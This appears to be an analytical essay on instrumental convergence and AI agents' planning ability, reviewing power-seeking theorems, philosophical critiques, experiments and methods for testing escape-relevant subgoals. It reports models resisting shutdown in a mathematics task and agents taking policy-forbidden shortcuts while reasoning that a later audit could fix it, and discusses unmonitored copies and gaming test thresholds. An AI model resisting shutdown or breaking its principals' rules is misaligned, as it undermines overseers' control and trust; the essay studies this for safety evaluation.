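Component tests measure how reliably an agent completes a given step, but not how reliably it chooses the right one. If a task has ten steps and the agent completes each chosen step 95% of the time, an agent that always chooses well succeeds about 60% of the time. An agent that chooses well 80% of the time at each step succeeds only about 6% of the time, although both would get the same score on component tests. The difference is smaller if the agent can notice a bad choice and recover.

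Some evidence suggests that agents have poor planning judgment. Kapoor and colleagues list poor prioritisation among the failures of an agent that ran a small shop, and METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful. But the newest models designed better ones, so this weakness may not last.

It is harder to show that an agent needs planning judgment to do harm. A criminal could choose the steps and leave the agent to carry them out. Some harmful projects, such as ransomware attacks, follow known methods. Even the agent with a 6% chance of success would have a better than 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

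But real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because one failure can alert people and make the next attempt harder. So the claim that an agent needs planning judgment is most plausible when the agent acts alone, has no known method to follow, and faces people who are watching for it.

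## Whether different aims lead to the same subgoals

Premise 1 of the argument from convergent subgoals is that a capable agent with almost any final aim benefits from staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping its options open. This comes close to implying that nearly every sensible plan begins with the same few steps. If that were true, an agent acting alone would need much less planning judgment. Omohundro and Bostrom supported the premise mainly with examples, which can't show how many aims it holds for. Later authors have tried to work that out mathematically, and their results give the most support to the claim about keeping options open and the least to the claim about gaining resources.

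### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the idea that different aims lead to the same subgoals, for a simplified kind of world. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021.

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. A *reward function* gives each state a number representing how much the agent's aim favours that state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

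Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because nothing the agent does can change it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, then has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two other states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

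POWER depends on which reward functions we average over. If we knew that the agent wanted only to be switched off, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about "most" reward functions, which they define by shuffling each function's rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible shufflings support the claim as contradict it.

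The proofs rely on swapping rewards. Suppose one action leads to a small set of options and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the small one. If a reward function favours the small set, we can swap the rewards it gives to that set with those it gives to the copy, and the new reward function favours the larger set. Each reward function that favours the small set therefore has its own partner that favours the larger set, so those favouring the small set can never outnumber those favouring the larger one.

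Turner and colleagues show that keeping more options open tends to be optimal at any discount rate, though few environments are symmetrical enough to meet the result's conditions exactly. Another result covers more environments, but only for agents that care about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state they can't leave if they could settle in several others. Shutdown is usually such a state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to avoid the nearby ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

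The part of premise 1 about resources has less support. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### A choice with five outcomes

Suppose an agent can either let its developer shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. We know nothing about its aim, so we give the five outcomes independent random values from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the agent must stay on to reach the best one is 4/5.

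Counting every possible arrangement gives the same answer without any random draws. Five different values can be arranged among the five outcomes in 120 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 24 of them, and another outcome gets it in the remaining 96.

The probability changes a great deal if the agent's values arise in some other way. The table gives examples, with probabilities between 0 and 1.

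| How the agent values the outcomes | Chance that staying on is better |
|---|---|
| Five independent draws | 80% |
| The four outcomes differ in ways it doesn't care about, so they share one draw | 50% |
| Five independent uniform draws, but resisting shutdown costs it 0.3 | About 50% |
| Training makes it prefer shutdown nine times in ten, and otherwise it has five independent draws | 8% |
| Its only aim is a task that it must be running to finish | 100% |

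AI companies don't choose their agents' aims at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their choices could make a subgoal such as avoiding shutdown more or less likely. A company might train an agent to accept shutdown, but it also rewards agents for finishing tasks, and an agent can't finish a task while it is switched off.

### A better branch may be hard to find

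The theorems are about optimal policies, so they show which branch is better for an agent that will make the best possible use of it. A real agent might not be able to do that.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Under some policy, you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They also describe an agent with 10^(10^10) possible actions. Half lead left, where the agent can easily find two outcomes. The other half lead right, where there are three outcomes. One action leads to the first, one leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third.

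If the values are independent and uniform, an optimal agent can expect 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left, so it has more POWER on the right. An agent that will never find the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, so it would do better going left. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the best policy it knows. By that measure, the agent can gain power by learning more about its world or by moving to a better position.

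An agent that escaped its developer's control might have many more outcomes open to it, but only if it could find the actions that led to them. Premise 1 can therefore be true of an agent that can't plan well enough to take advantage of it.

Heading for the state with the most POWER isn't always optimal. In another of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first route is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. If an agent needs to send one email, raising money first is likely to be a detour too.

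Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They found similar power-seeking tendencies in many *retargetable* decision-makers, roughly those whose choices someone can redirect by changing a setting such as the reward. This extends the result to some agents that learn imperfectly, but it still describes what happens across many possible settings and doesn't show that a particular agent can carry out a long plan.

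### Worth having but not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom conflated the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them with the claim that the agent would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first.

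To see what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires. He represents her desires by a number for each complete way the world could turn out. He then asks whether she has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a given act from a menu of n. This is a low bar, since an act could clear it and still be unlikely. He finds only three biases:

- Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
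- She is more likely to choose acts that preserve her present desires.
- She is more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Staying alive may give an agent more choices in a particular case, as it does in the example with five outcomes, but an agent locked in a vault is still running and has almost no choices. The bias towards acts that open up more choices can also conflict with the bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and Gallow says he has no idea which would be stronger in a given decision.

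Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's result about resources depends heavily on how he generates desires. If each complete world gets its own independent value, then Sia has no more reason to like a world with a million paperclips than a world with none, even if she loves the world with 999,999. Real aims are rarely like that. An agent that wants paperclips, or influence, usually wants more of them, and resources help produce more of many things. I think this is the best reply to Gallow, although it relies on an assumption about what real aims have in common. Gallow asks people who object to his way of spreading probabilities over desires to say which one they would use instead.

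### How far ignorance of the aim can take us

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends what he calls a grain of truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power. He describes an agent's position by its *lotteries*, all the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. He treats the agent's aim as random and assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no aim is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

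If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some more, this agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first, because it can improve on its favorite lottery from the second by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Survival roughly fits the pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens if it does nothing. A running agent could also do nothing, so surviving takes no lottery away. Money, energy and computing power fit less neatly, because few resources help with every aim. Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely fit perfectly, since most close off some possibilities while opening others.

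When neither set of lotteries contains the other, ignorance of the agent's aim may leave us with no prediction. Consider five outcomes again, with two positions to choose between:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other four with a probability of 1/4 each.
- In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/7, leaving the other four at 1/7 each.

An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster is certain to succeed in the first position but has a 6/7 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has a 1/4 chance in the first position and a 3/7 chance in the second. So the two agents disagree about which position is more powerful. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict in every case what agents with unknown aims will tend to choose.

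The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any aim. Tarsney thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what even the strongest agents will do if they face rivals and high costs. Premise 1 is therefore most informative about agents far more capable than the ones people now test, and less so about an agent deciding whether to rent its first server.

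### The extra premises needed for catastrophe

David Thorstad grants much of this and asks what else would have to be shown to conclude that disaster follows. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that agents have several goals and weigh them against each other. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Showing that agents will disempower humanity therefore requires showing both that they would value power and that they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

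He also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose the developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the set. If Dreamland has 16 states, staying on still has four outcomes, and the values of the outcomes are independent, the best outcome has an 80% chance (16/20) of being in Dreamland. By the same reasoning that led us to expect agents to resist shutdown, we should now expect them to enter Dreamland.

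A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all 16 dreams as more or less the same. That is plausible, but then we can't predict behaviour by counting states. We need to know which differences the agent cares about, and if we assume anything about that, we are no longer reasoning from ignorance of its aims.

Thorstad adds that shuffling an agent's values is a poor guide to what it will do with the values it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had these values the other way round. An AI trained on a lot of human text may also be unlikely to have ended up with an arbitrary arrangement of values. To support this, he reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give people tumours for research. This is weak evidence,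 because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when carrying out a task.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies the same reasoning to self-preservation. Staying on may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We can't infer that the agent will resist shutdown unless we know all of its goals and how much weight it gives each.

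These objections weaken predictions about what agents will do more than they weaken the argument for testing agents' abilities, since a criminal could give an agent whatever aim is needed. But if premise 1 holds only for most aims, or only when power is easy to gain, a short list of convergent subgoals will miss some dangerous agents.

### What agents have done in experiments

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of attempts. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction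 brought its rate down to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore probably came from unclear instructions. The models had been told to solve problems, with little guidance about which instruction took priority.

In *Instrumental Choices* (May 2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tried to remove that ambiguity by building seven realistic office-style tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each task had an official procedure and a possible shortcut, which company policy forbade in most versions. Some shortcuts involved avoiding shutdown or taking extra resources, and others involved related behaviours for comparison. The prompts never suggested taking the shortcuts.

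Each task had eight variants, which differed in whether anyone was watching, how clear the policy was, how much was at stake, whether the policy allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official procedure worked. Ten models attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs then checked each environment separately for whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had used the shortcut.

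After reviewing two ambiguous runs by hand, the team counted 86 runs with the behaviour, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models produced 57 of these (66.3%), each showing the behaviour in about 17% of its runs. The other eight models together showed it in 2.2% of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases.

| Change to the task | Effect on the rate |
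|---|---|
| Block the official procedure, so that only the shortcut can finish the task | +15.7 percentage points |
| Allow the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Make the policy vague | +4.8 points |
| Make the stakes critical | No comparable rise |
| Make an allowed shortcut useless | −7.6 points, compared with an allowed and useful one |

The models used the shortcut less when it didn't help, much as the theory would predict. But the policy allowed the shortcut in both of those variants, so this comparison shows that models respond to usefulness, not that they disobey. The evidence of disobedience comes mainly from blocking the official procedure, which added about 33 cases in 210 runs. Even then, the models finished the task only 12% of the time.

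The differences between models are a bigger problem for inferring behaviour from incentives. All ten models faced the same tasks and would have finished more of them by using the shortcut, yet two used it fairly often and two never did. This fits Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what it pursues, and Thorstad's claim that an agent's training and other goals matter. However, some models acknowledged the policy and then broke it, reasoning that someone could sort it out in a later audit. That is a reason not to put much trust in GPT-4o's good answer about cancer research.

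The behaviour was also fairly easy to reduce. In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the highest rates, again blocking the official procedure. The models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: adding a reminder of the policy, spelling out what was forbidden, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. The samples are small, and newer models might behave differently.

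### Vague aims and assigned tasks

In both experiments, the agent had a definite task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests. In the most common pattern, an agent tried the official procedure, got stuck, and then took the shortcut. Agents can evidently pursue resources or continued operation as a means to finishing an ordinary assignment, without having a grand or open-ended aim. Omohundro's robot likewise needed only the goal of playing chess.

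But it isn't clear that an agent with a vague aim would behave the same way. The largest rise came when an agent could finish its task only by taking the shortcut, which requires the task to have a definite end. An agent told to become influential is seldom stuck like this. If it can't raise money, it can write essays or make friends, or settle for a small amount of influence. So it might have less reason to break a rule at any particular moment.

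An open-ended aim has no stopping rule, so it might produce fewer sudden violations and more gradual accumulation. A test lasting one short task would miss that accumulation. Testing this would require keeping the environment the same, varying the aim from a precise assignment to something like "become influential", and running the agents long enough to see what they collected.

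## Whether staying running and gaining resources have exact success conditions

Premise 2 of the argument from convergent subgoals is that each subgoal has a clear success condition, which an observer could check by looking once at a process or a bank balance. But an agent trying to stay in operation also needs to keep running after the check, and an agent raising money needs to be able to spend it later. An observer who looks once may therefore check only part of what the agent needs.

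### Reaching a state and keeping it

Getting a server password means reaching a state, while staying in operation means keeping something true. Computer scientists met the same difference when trying to prove that programs work. Leslie Lamport described it in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it precise. Informally, a *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually does. The bad thing needn't harm anyone and could just be a crash.

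Alpern and Schneider treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a point after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

"Always running" is a safety property. If the log records even one stop, the agent has failed, and nothing it does later can change that. But a log with no stops never proves success, however long it is, because the process could still stop later. "Holds $10,000 at some point" is a liveness property. A log proves success once it records that balance, but it can never prove failure, because the agent could still reach the balance later.

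Neither description quite fits a software agent, which can survive being switched off if something starts it again. One of Kinniment and colleagues' tasks was to write a script that restarts the agent. Such an agent needs every stop to be followed eventually by a restart, which is the kind of requirement Alpern and Schneider call a *leads-to* property. If the requirement has no deadline, no finite log can show whether it is met, because a stopped agent might still restart and a running one might later stop for good.

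A deadline solves the problem, as the table shows.

| Condition | Earliest proof of success | Earliest proof of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hold $10,000 at some point | When the balance reaches $10,000 | Never |
| Hold $10,000 at some point before April | When the balance reaches $10,000 | The end of March |
| Run without stopping until Friday | Friday | When the process stops |
| Run without stopping for ever | Never | When the process stops |
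| Restart after every stop, for ever | Never | Never |

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines the *certificate time* as the first step at which the record so far guarantees success. This is the moment of arrival for a goal of reaching something, and the end of the period for a goal of never entering a room. An agent can therefore pass a test of survival only at the end of the period, but it could pass a test of reaching something in the first minute.

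Testers can't run an agent indefinitely, so they have to estimate long survival from short runs. If an agent faces the same independent risk of being stopped every day, testers would need to see about 1,580 days (more than four years) without a stop to conclude with 95% confidence that it has at least an even chance of lasting another year. They could collect those days in a month by running 53 copies at once. But the risks probably aren't independent or constant, since someone who finds one copy is likely to look for the others.

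The choice of deadline also matters. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property, and one of their examples has the form "A until B". An agent that must stay on until it finishes a report fits this form. The safety part is that it doesn't stop before the report is finished, and the liveness part is that it eventually finishes. The end point comes from the final aim. When the aim is open-ended, the tester has to choose an end point, such as "until Friday", and an agent could pass the test by using up all the resources it needs after Friday.

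### More money and enough money

A gain in resources is easy to check, but the goal of gaining more has no finishing point. An agent that finds a dollar and one that earns a million both have more money than before, and both could still get more.

The goal of getting enough money has a finishing point, but only someone who knows what the money is for can identify it. If an agent plans to run one copy of itself for ten months on a server that costs $400 a month, it needs $4,000. If it plans to run 50 copies this way, it needs $200,000. An agent with $10,000 has enough for the first plan but not the second, so a tester who doesn't know the plan can't tell whether the agent has reached its goal.

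An agent that raises money before deciding what it means by influence doesn't know either, so it has no figure at which to stop.

The usual solution is for the tester to pick a figure and a date.

### Ten thousand dollars at the end of the month

Suppose an agent starts March with an empty bank account and must have $10,000 in it at midnight on 31 March. This success condition is exact, and a program can check it by reading the balance at that time and recording a pass or a fail.

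One agent builds websites for five clients, who pay $2,000 each. Another opens an online shop and takes advance payment of $50 each for 200 pairs of headphones that it doesn't have and can't get. Both accounts hold $10,000 at midnight, so both agents pass. By noon on 1 April, enough customers have complained that the bank freezes the shop's account.

The tester could add to the condition in order to exclude the shop:

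- *The agent must be able to withdraw the money at the end of 1 April.* This fails the shop, but it would pass a shop whose customers complained a day later.
- *It must be able to withdraw the money throughout April.* This fails the slower shop too, but it passes an agent that borrowed the $10,000 and has to repay it in May.
- *It must hold $10,000 after subtracting everything it owes.* This excludes the loan and the undelivered headphones, though someone may have to judge which customers are entitled to refunds.

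An agent could satisfy all three and still ruin its prospects, for example by selling the only server it runs on to raise the money.

The tester is trying to write down something like this:

W(t) ≥ C(t) for every date t from the end of March to the end of the plan

W(t) is the total that the agent could have withdrawn from the account by date t, and C(t) is the total that its plan requires it to have paid out by then. The bank's records may be enough to determine W(t). But C(t) and the end date come from the plan, so a test that specifies only the subgoal doesn't include them.

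The same fraud can even succeed or fail depending on what the agent plans to do with the money. Suppose the agent with the shop needs the money only to pay for a $9,000 server rental at 9 a.m. on 1 April. If the payment goes through and the bank doesn't reverse it, the freeze at noon hardly affects the plan, and the fraud has served its purpose. If the payment is instead scheduled for 2 April, the freeze stops it and the fraud fails.

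So a tester can make "raise money" as exact as they like, but exactness doesn't guarantee that the condition matches what the agent needs. (An agent that exploits such a mismatch on purpose is a further problem. The agent with the shop might simply have planned badly.)

### The unstated part of a subgoal

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a general reason for this mismatch. In its example, someone's only final aim is to bake a chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, it doesn't matter to the baker. The baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a subgoal. If the oven melts just after the baker gets the cocoa, or the eggs break in the rush to the shop, the baker has the cocoa but can't make the cake.

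They conclude that a subgoal comes with "implicit constraints" against making the other subgoals much harder. A final aim has no such constraints because it doesn't serve a further aim.

In their next example, a chef bakes the cake for a customer, and the final aim is the restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the constraints now cover anything that future dishes might need. Other chefs share the kitchen, so the chef also has to put the eggs back where the others will look. Wentworth and Lorell are interested in this mainly because it resembles *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They suggest that an AI whose goals were all of this kind might be safer.

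Their essay doesn't discuss whether subgoals are checkable, but their argument affects premise 2. If they are right, a subgoal has a stated part, such as having cocoa, and an unstated part, such as not ruining the rest of the plan. Anyone can check the stated part, but the unstated part is harder to check the less they know about the plan. The home baker has a recipe and can check a short list: eggs, milk, flour and a working oven. The chef would need a much longer list and could never be sure it was complete. An agent that wants influence is in a worse position, because the chef at least knows that tomorrow's customers will want food. A subgoal that seems checkable is therefore still vague in its unstated part.

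Byrnes (2026), in the discussion of *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, describes a smaller case. Someone wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. Only the dryer's hottest setting will dry it in time, but that will shrink it. The shrunken sweater would still pass a check for dryness. Byrnes thinks people usually avoid such mistakes because they keep the evening in mind while they deal with the sweater. A commenter replied that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

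Wentworth and Lorell's restaurant example also gives premise 2 some support. In the restaurant, many different jobs need clean plates, empty counters and money, so a chef who protects those three things will avoid spoiling most of the other chefs' work without knowing what it is. If the same held for agents in general, a tester could use one list of constraints for every aim. The constraints might be that the agent's accounts are still open, its server is still paid for, and nobody has started looking for it. These are all fairly checkable, at least in a simulated environment where the tester plays the other people.

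Such a list would catch many bad passes, including the shop, but it would also reject some good plans. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a restaurant sometimes has to close for renovation, which makes every chef's work impossible for a while but may still be best for the restaurant. An agent might likewise be right to abandon an account or switch itself off for a month. Another commenter, who works on corrigibility, finds that constraints are usually "brittle or crippling", meaning that an agent can get round them or can hardly do anything under them.

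A third commenter called money a very special instrumental goal and warned against generalising from it. This warning applies to the $10,000 example too, and it further weakens premise 2, because a bank balance is exact to the cent and there is no comparable record of how far an administrator trusts an agent. If even the goal of getting money has an unstated part that is this hard to write down, goals involving trust and access are unlikely to be easier to specify.

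### Measuring power without naming a goal

A tester might avoid the problem by directly measuring how much an agent can do. The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues averages over many possible aims. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure that doesn't involve aims. They defined *empowerment* as the "information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel".

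The idea is to treat the world as a telephone line. The agent puts in actions at one end, and at the other end its own sensors pick up the results. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions could carry to its later sensor readings:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(S; A | r)

Here r is the current state of the world, A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I is mutual information, as in Barnett and Gillen's condition. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) over action sequences, so the result depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

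If each sequence of actions leads to one definite reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. An agent that can bring about eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. An agent that can bring about only one has 0 bits, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, describe as equivalent to death from the point of view of empowerment. They also report that the original examples included money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium. One number could therefore cover staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping options open.

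This measure also handles the frozen account well. Suppose $10,000 lets an agent buy any one of seven services or buy nothing. That gives it eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits. Once the bank freezes the account, the agent can only buy nothing, which is one outcome, or 0 bits. The calculation doesn't require a rule about freezing or knowledge of what the money was for.

Empowerment is very hard to calculate outside small worlds. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay still. This gives 5ⁿ possible sequences of n actions, or 3,125 for five steps and about 95 trillion for twenty. An agent with a command line has far more than five actions at each step. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the calculation "notoriously expensive", and according to *Changing the Environment Based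 on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), no general algorithm exists when actions and readings vary continuously. Researchers use sampling and other approximations instead.

Computing the formula requires knowing what would happen after every sequence of actions, including those the agent never tries, so faster computers wouldn't be enough. A tester can find this out in a simulated maze by running every sequence. For an agent on the internet, the tester would have to know how a particular administrator would answer every email the agent could send.

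Someone also has to decide what the sensors detect. In the example with seven services, the answer is 3 bits only if the sensors can tell all eight outcomes apart. If they detect only whether the agent bought anything, the answer is 1 bit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by adding a sensor that selects which parts of the future the agent seeks to control. This is sensible, but it brings back a judgment about what matters.

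Without such a judgment, empowerment doesn't distinguish useful options from useless ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person has one of four goals and three steps to achieve it, and a robot decides which controls will respond. If the robot connects seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the robot instead connects the controls that lead to the goals, the person can achieve any of the four at any of the three steps, or do nothing, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. Empowerment is much higher with the switches, even though they leave the person unable to achieve their goal.

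An agent doesn't always need high empowerment, even when its options are useful. Salge and colleagues note that a program built to maximise empowerment won't seek out a desired state with low empowerment. An agent that spends its $10,000 on the server it needs is closer to its aim, though it may have fewer options afterwards.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a measure that an observer can calculate from ordinary logs. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal by chance. If they succeed 90% of the time and chance would give 25%, their actions are clearly making a difference. But the observer first has to list the possible goals and know which one each person was pursuing, and the observer lacks this information when an agent's aim is vague or hidden.

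### Thresholds for testers and defenders

A defender of premise 2 can reply that none of this matters much for safety. A developer worried about escape doesn't need to know whether the agent's plan is going well. They can set a threshold, such as an unauthorised copy running for an hour on an outside server, and treat any crossing as an emergency. The agent with the shop shows why this is reasonable, since 200 customers lost their money even if the fraud was useless to the agent.

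The theory of safety properties supports this reply. "No unauthorised copy ever runs" is a safety property, so if the developer fails to maintain it, the failure happens at a definite moment. A copy that an agent makes only to carry out some later, vaguer plan violates the property as clearly as any other. The developer doesn't have to work out C(t) or what the agent means by influence.

The moment of failure is definite, but the developer might not see it, since an agent could put the copy on a machine that nobody is monitoring. A single threshold also can't separate serious cases from trivial ones, because the danger depends on what the agent can do next. An agent with $10,000 it can spend is more worrying than one with $10,000 in a frozen account, even if both set off the same alarm.

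This second limit matters more when testers use a threshold to predict what an agent could do in the real world. The agent with the shop passed a test of raising money, but its proceeds couldn't have paid for a server for long. Passes like this increase q, the probability that an agent incapable of autonomous replication passes the test.

Testers can exclude many of these passes without listing them by making each step depend on the one before. They could require the agent to rent a server with the money it has raised, paying weekly, and keep a copy running there for a month. A frozen account would stop the agent at the second payment, even if nobody had thought of frozen accounts when writing the test. The conditions would all be exact and much closer to what an escaping agent would need. But they would be closer because the tester had decided what the money was for, and an agent acting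 alone would have to decide that itself.

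## How hard it is to choose and order subgoals

Even if a tester could write an exact success condition for every subgoal an agent might need, including the unstated parts, the agent would still have to choose and order those subgoals. Researchers in *automated planning*, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions leading from a starting point to a goal, have worked on this difficulty for decades. Their problems have definite goals, so they don't involve making a vague aim precise, but they show how hard choosing and ordering subgoals can be even when everything is checkable.

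### What good subgoals save

The simplest planner tries every path. If it can choose among b actions at each step (the *branching factor*) and the shortest solution takes d steps (the *depth*), there are b^d paths of that length. Three actions and 12 steps give 3^12 = 531,441 paths.

In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf analysed how much subgoals can reduce this cost. Suppose k subgoals divide the route into k equal legs, and reaching the last subgoal achieves the aim. The planner can then search one leg at a time, and the cost falls from about b^d to about

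k · b^(d/k)

With three subgoals, each leg of the 12-step route takes four steps and has 3^4 = 81 paths. The planner searches at most 3 × 81 = 243 paths, about 2,200 times fewer than it would without subgoals.

Subgoals reduce search more for longer plans. With a subgoal every four steps, a 24-step plan requires searching 486 paths, compared with about 282 billion without subgoals. Similarly, *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under certain assumptions, planning first in outline and then in detail makes the amount of search grow in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially.

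Korf's formula assumes that the legs are equal. If they take two, two and eight steps, there are 9 + 9 + 6,561 = 6,579 paths to search, nearly all of them in the longest leg. So if an escaping agent's hardest problem is getting past an administrator, easy subgoals before and after it will hardly help. The formula also assumes that the subgoals lie on a shortest route, that reaching one never spoils another or leads to a dead end, and that the planner already has the right subgoals in the right order.

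### Picking three subgoals from ten

To see how much the last assumption matters, suppose the agent has ten candidate subgoals, and only one sequence of three leads to its aim. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible sequences. If the agent tries them blindly and searches up to 243 paths for each, it may have to search 720 × 243 = 174,960 paths. The table shows how partial knowledge would help.

| What the agent knows | Sequences to try | Paths in the worst case |
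|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | None | 531,441 |
| Ten candidates | 720 | 174,960 |
| Ten candidates, and the correct order for any three of them | 120 | 29,160 |
| The right three, but not their order | 6 | 1,458 |
| The right three in the right order | 1 | 243 |

In this example, choosing subgoals is harder than ordering them. Knowing which three to pursue cuts the search by a factor of 120, while knowing only their order cuts it by a factor of 6. The agent doesn't have to be certain of the sequence, because if the right one is among its first five guesses, it searches at most 1,215 paths.

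Checkable subgoals can also make choosing easier. An agent that searches all 81 four-step paths from the start can test every end point against all ten conditions, so one search shows which candidates it can reach first. If it does the same from each subgoal it reaches, it needs at most 1 + 10 + 90 = 101 searches, or 8,181 paths. It still doesn't know which subgoals matter, but exact checks let it avoid most of the repeated work.

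A list of candidates is much less useful if it might be incomplete. If the right sequence isn't on the list, the blind agent searches 174,960 paths and then has to search another 531,441. Based on these worst-case counts, the agent should try the list only if the list has at least a one-in-three chance of containing the right sequence.

For longer plans, even guessing blindly from a good list of subgoals can be worthwhile. If the route takes 24 steps and three subgoals divide it into legs of eight, trying all 720 sequences means searching about 14 million paths, roughly 1/20,000 as many as without subgoals. An agent with poor planning judgment can therefore gain a lot from such a list if it can try sequences without consequences, as it might in a simulation.

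### Two subgoals that obstruct each other

The Sussman anomaly, a standard puzzle that Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s, shows why two subgoals can be harder to achieve together than separately. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on top of A. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Its two subgoals are to put A on B and to put B on C, and anyone can check either by looking.

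The table shows what happens when the robot takes the quickest route to one subgoal before considering the other, and when it considers both from the start.

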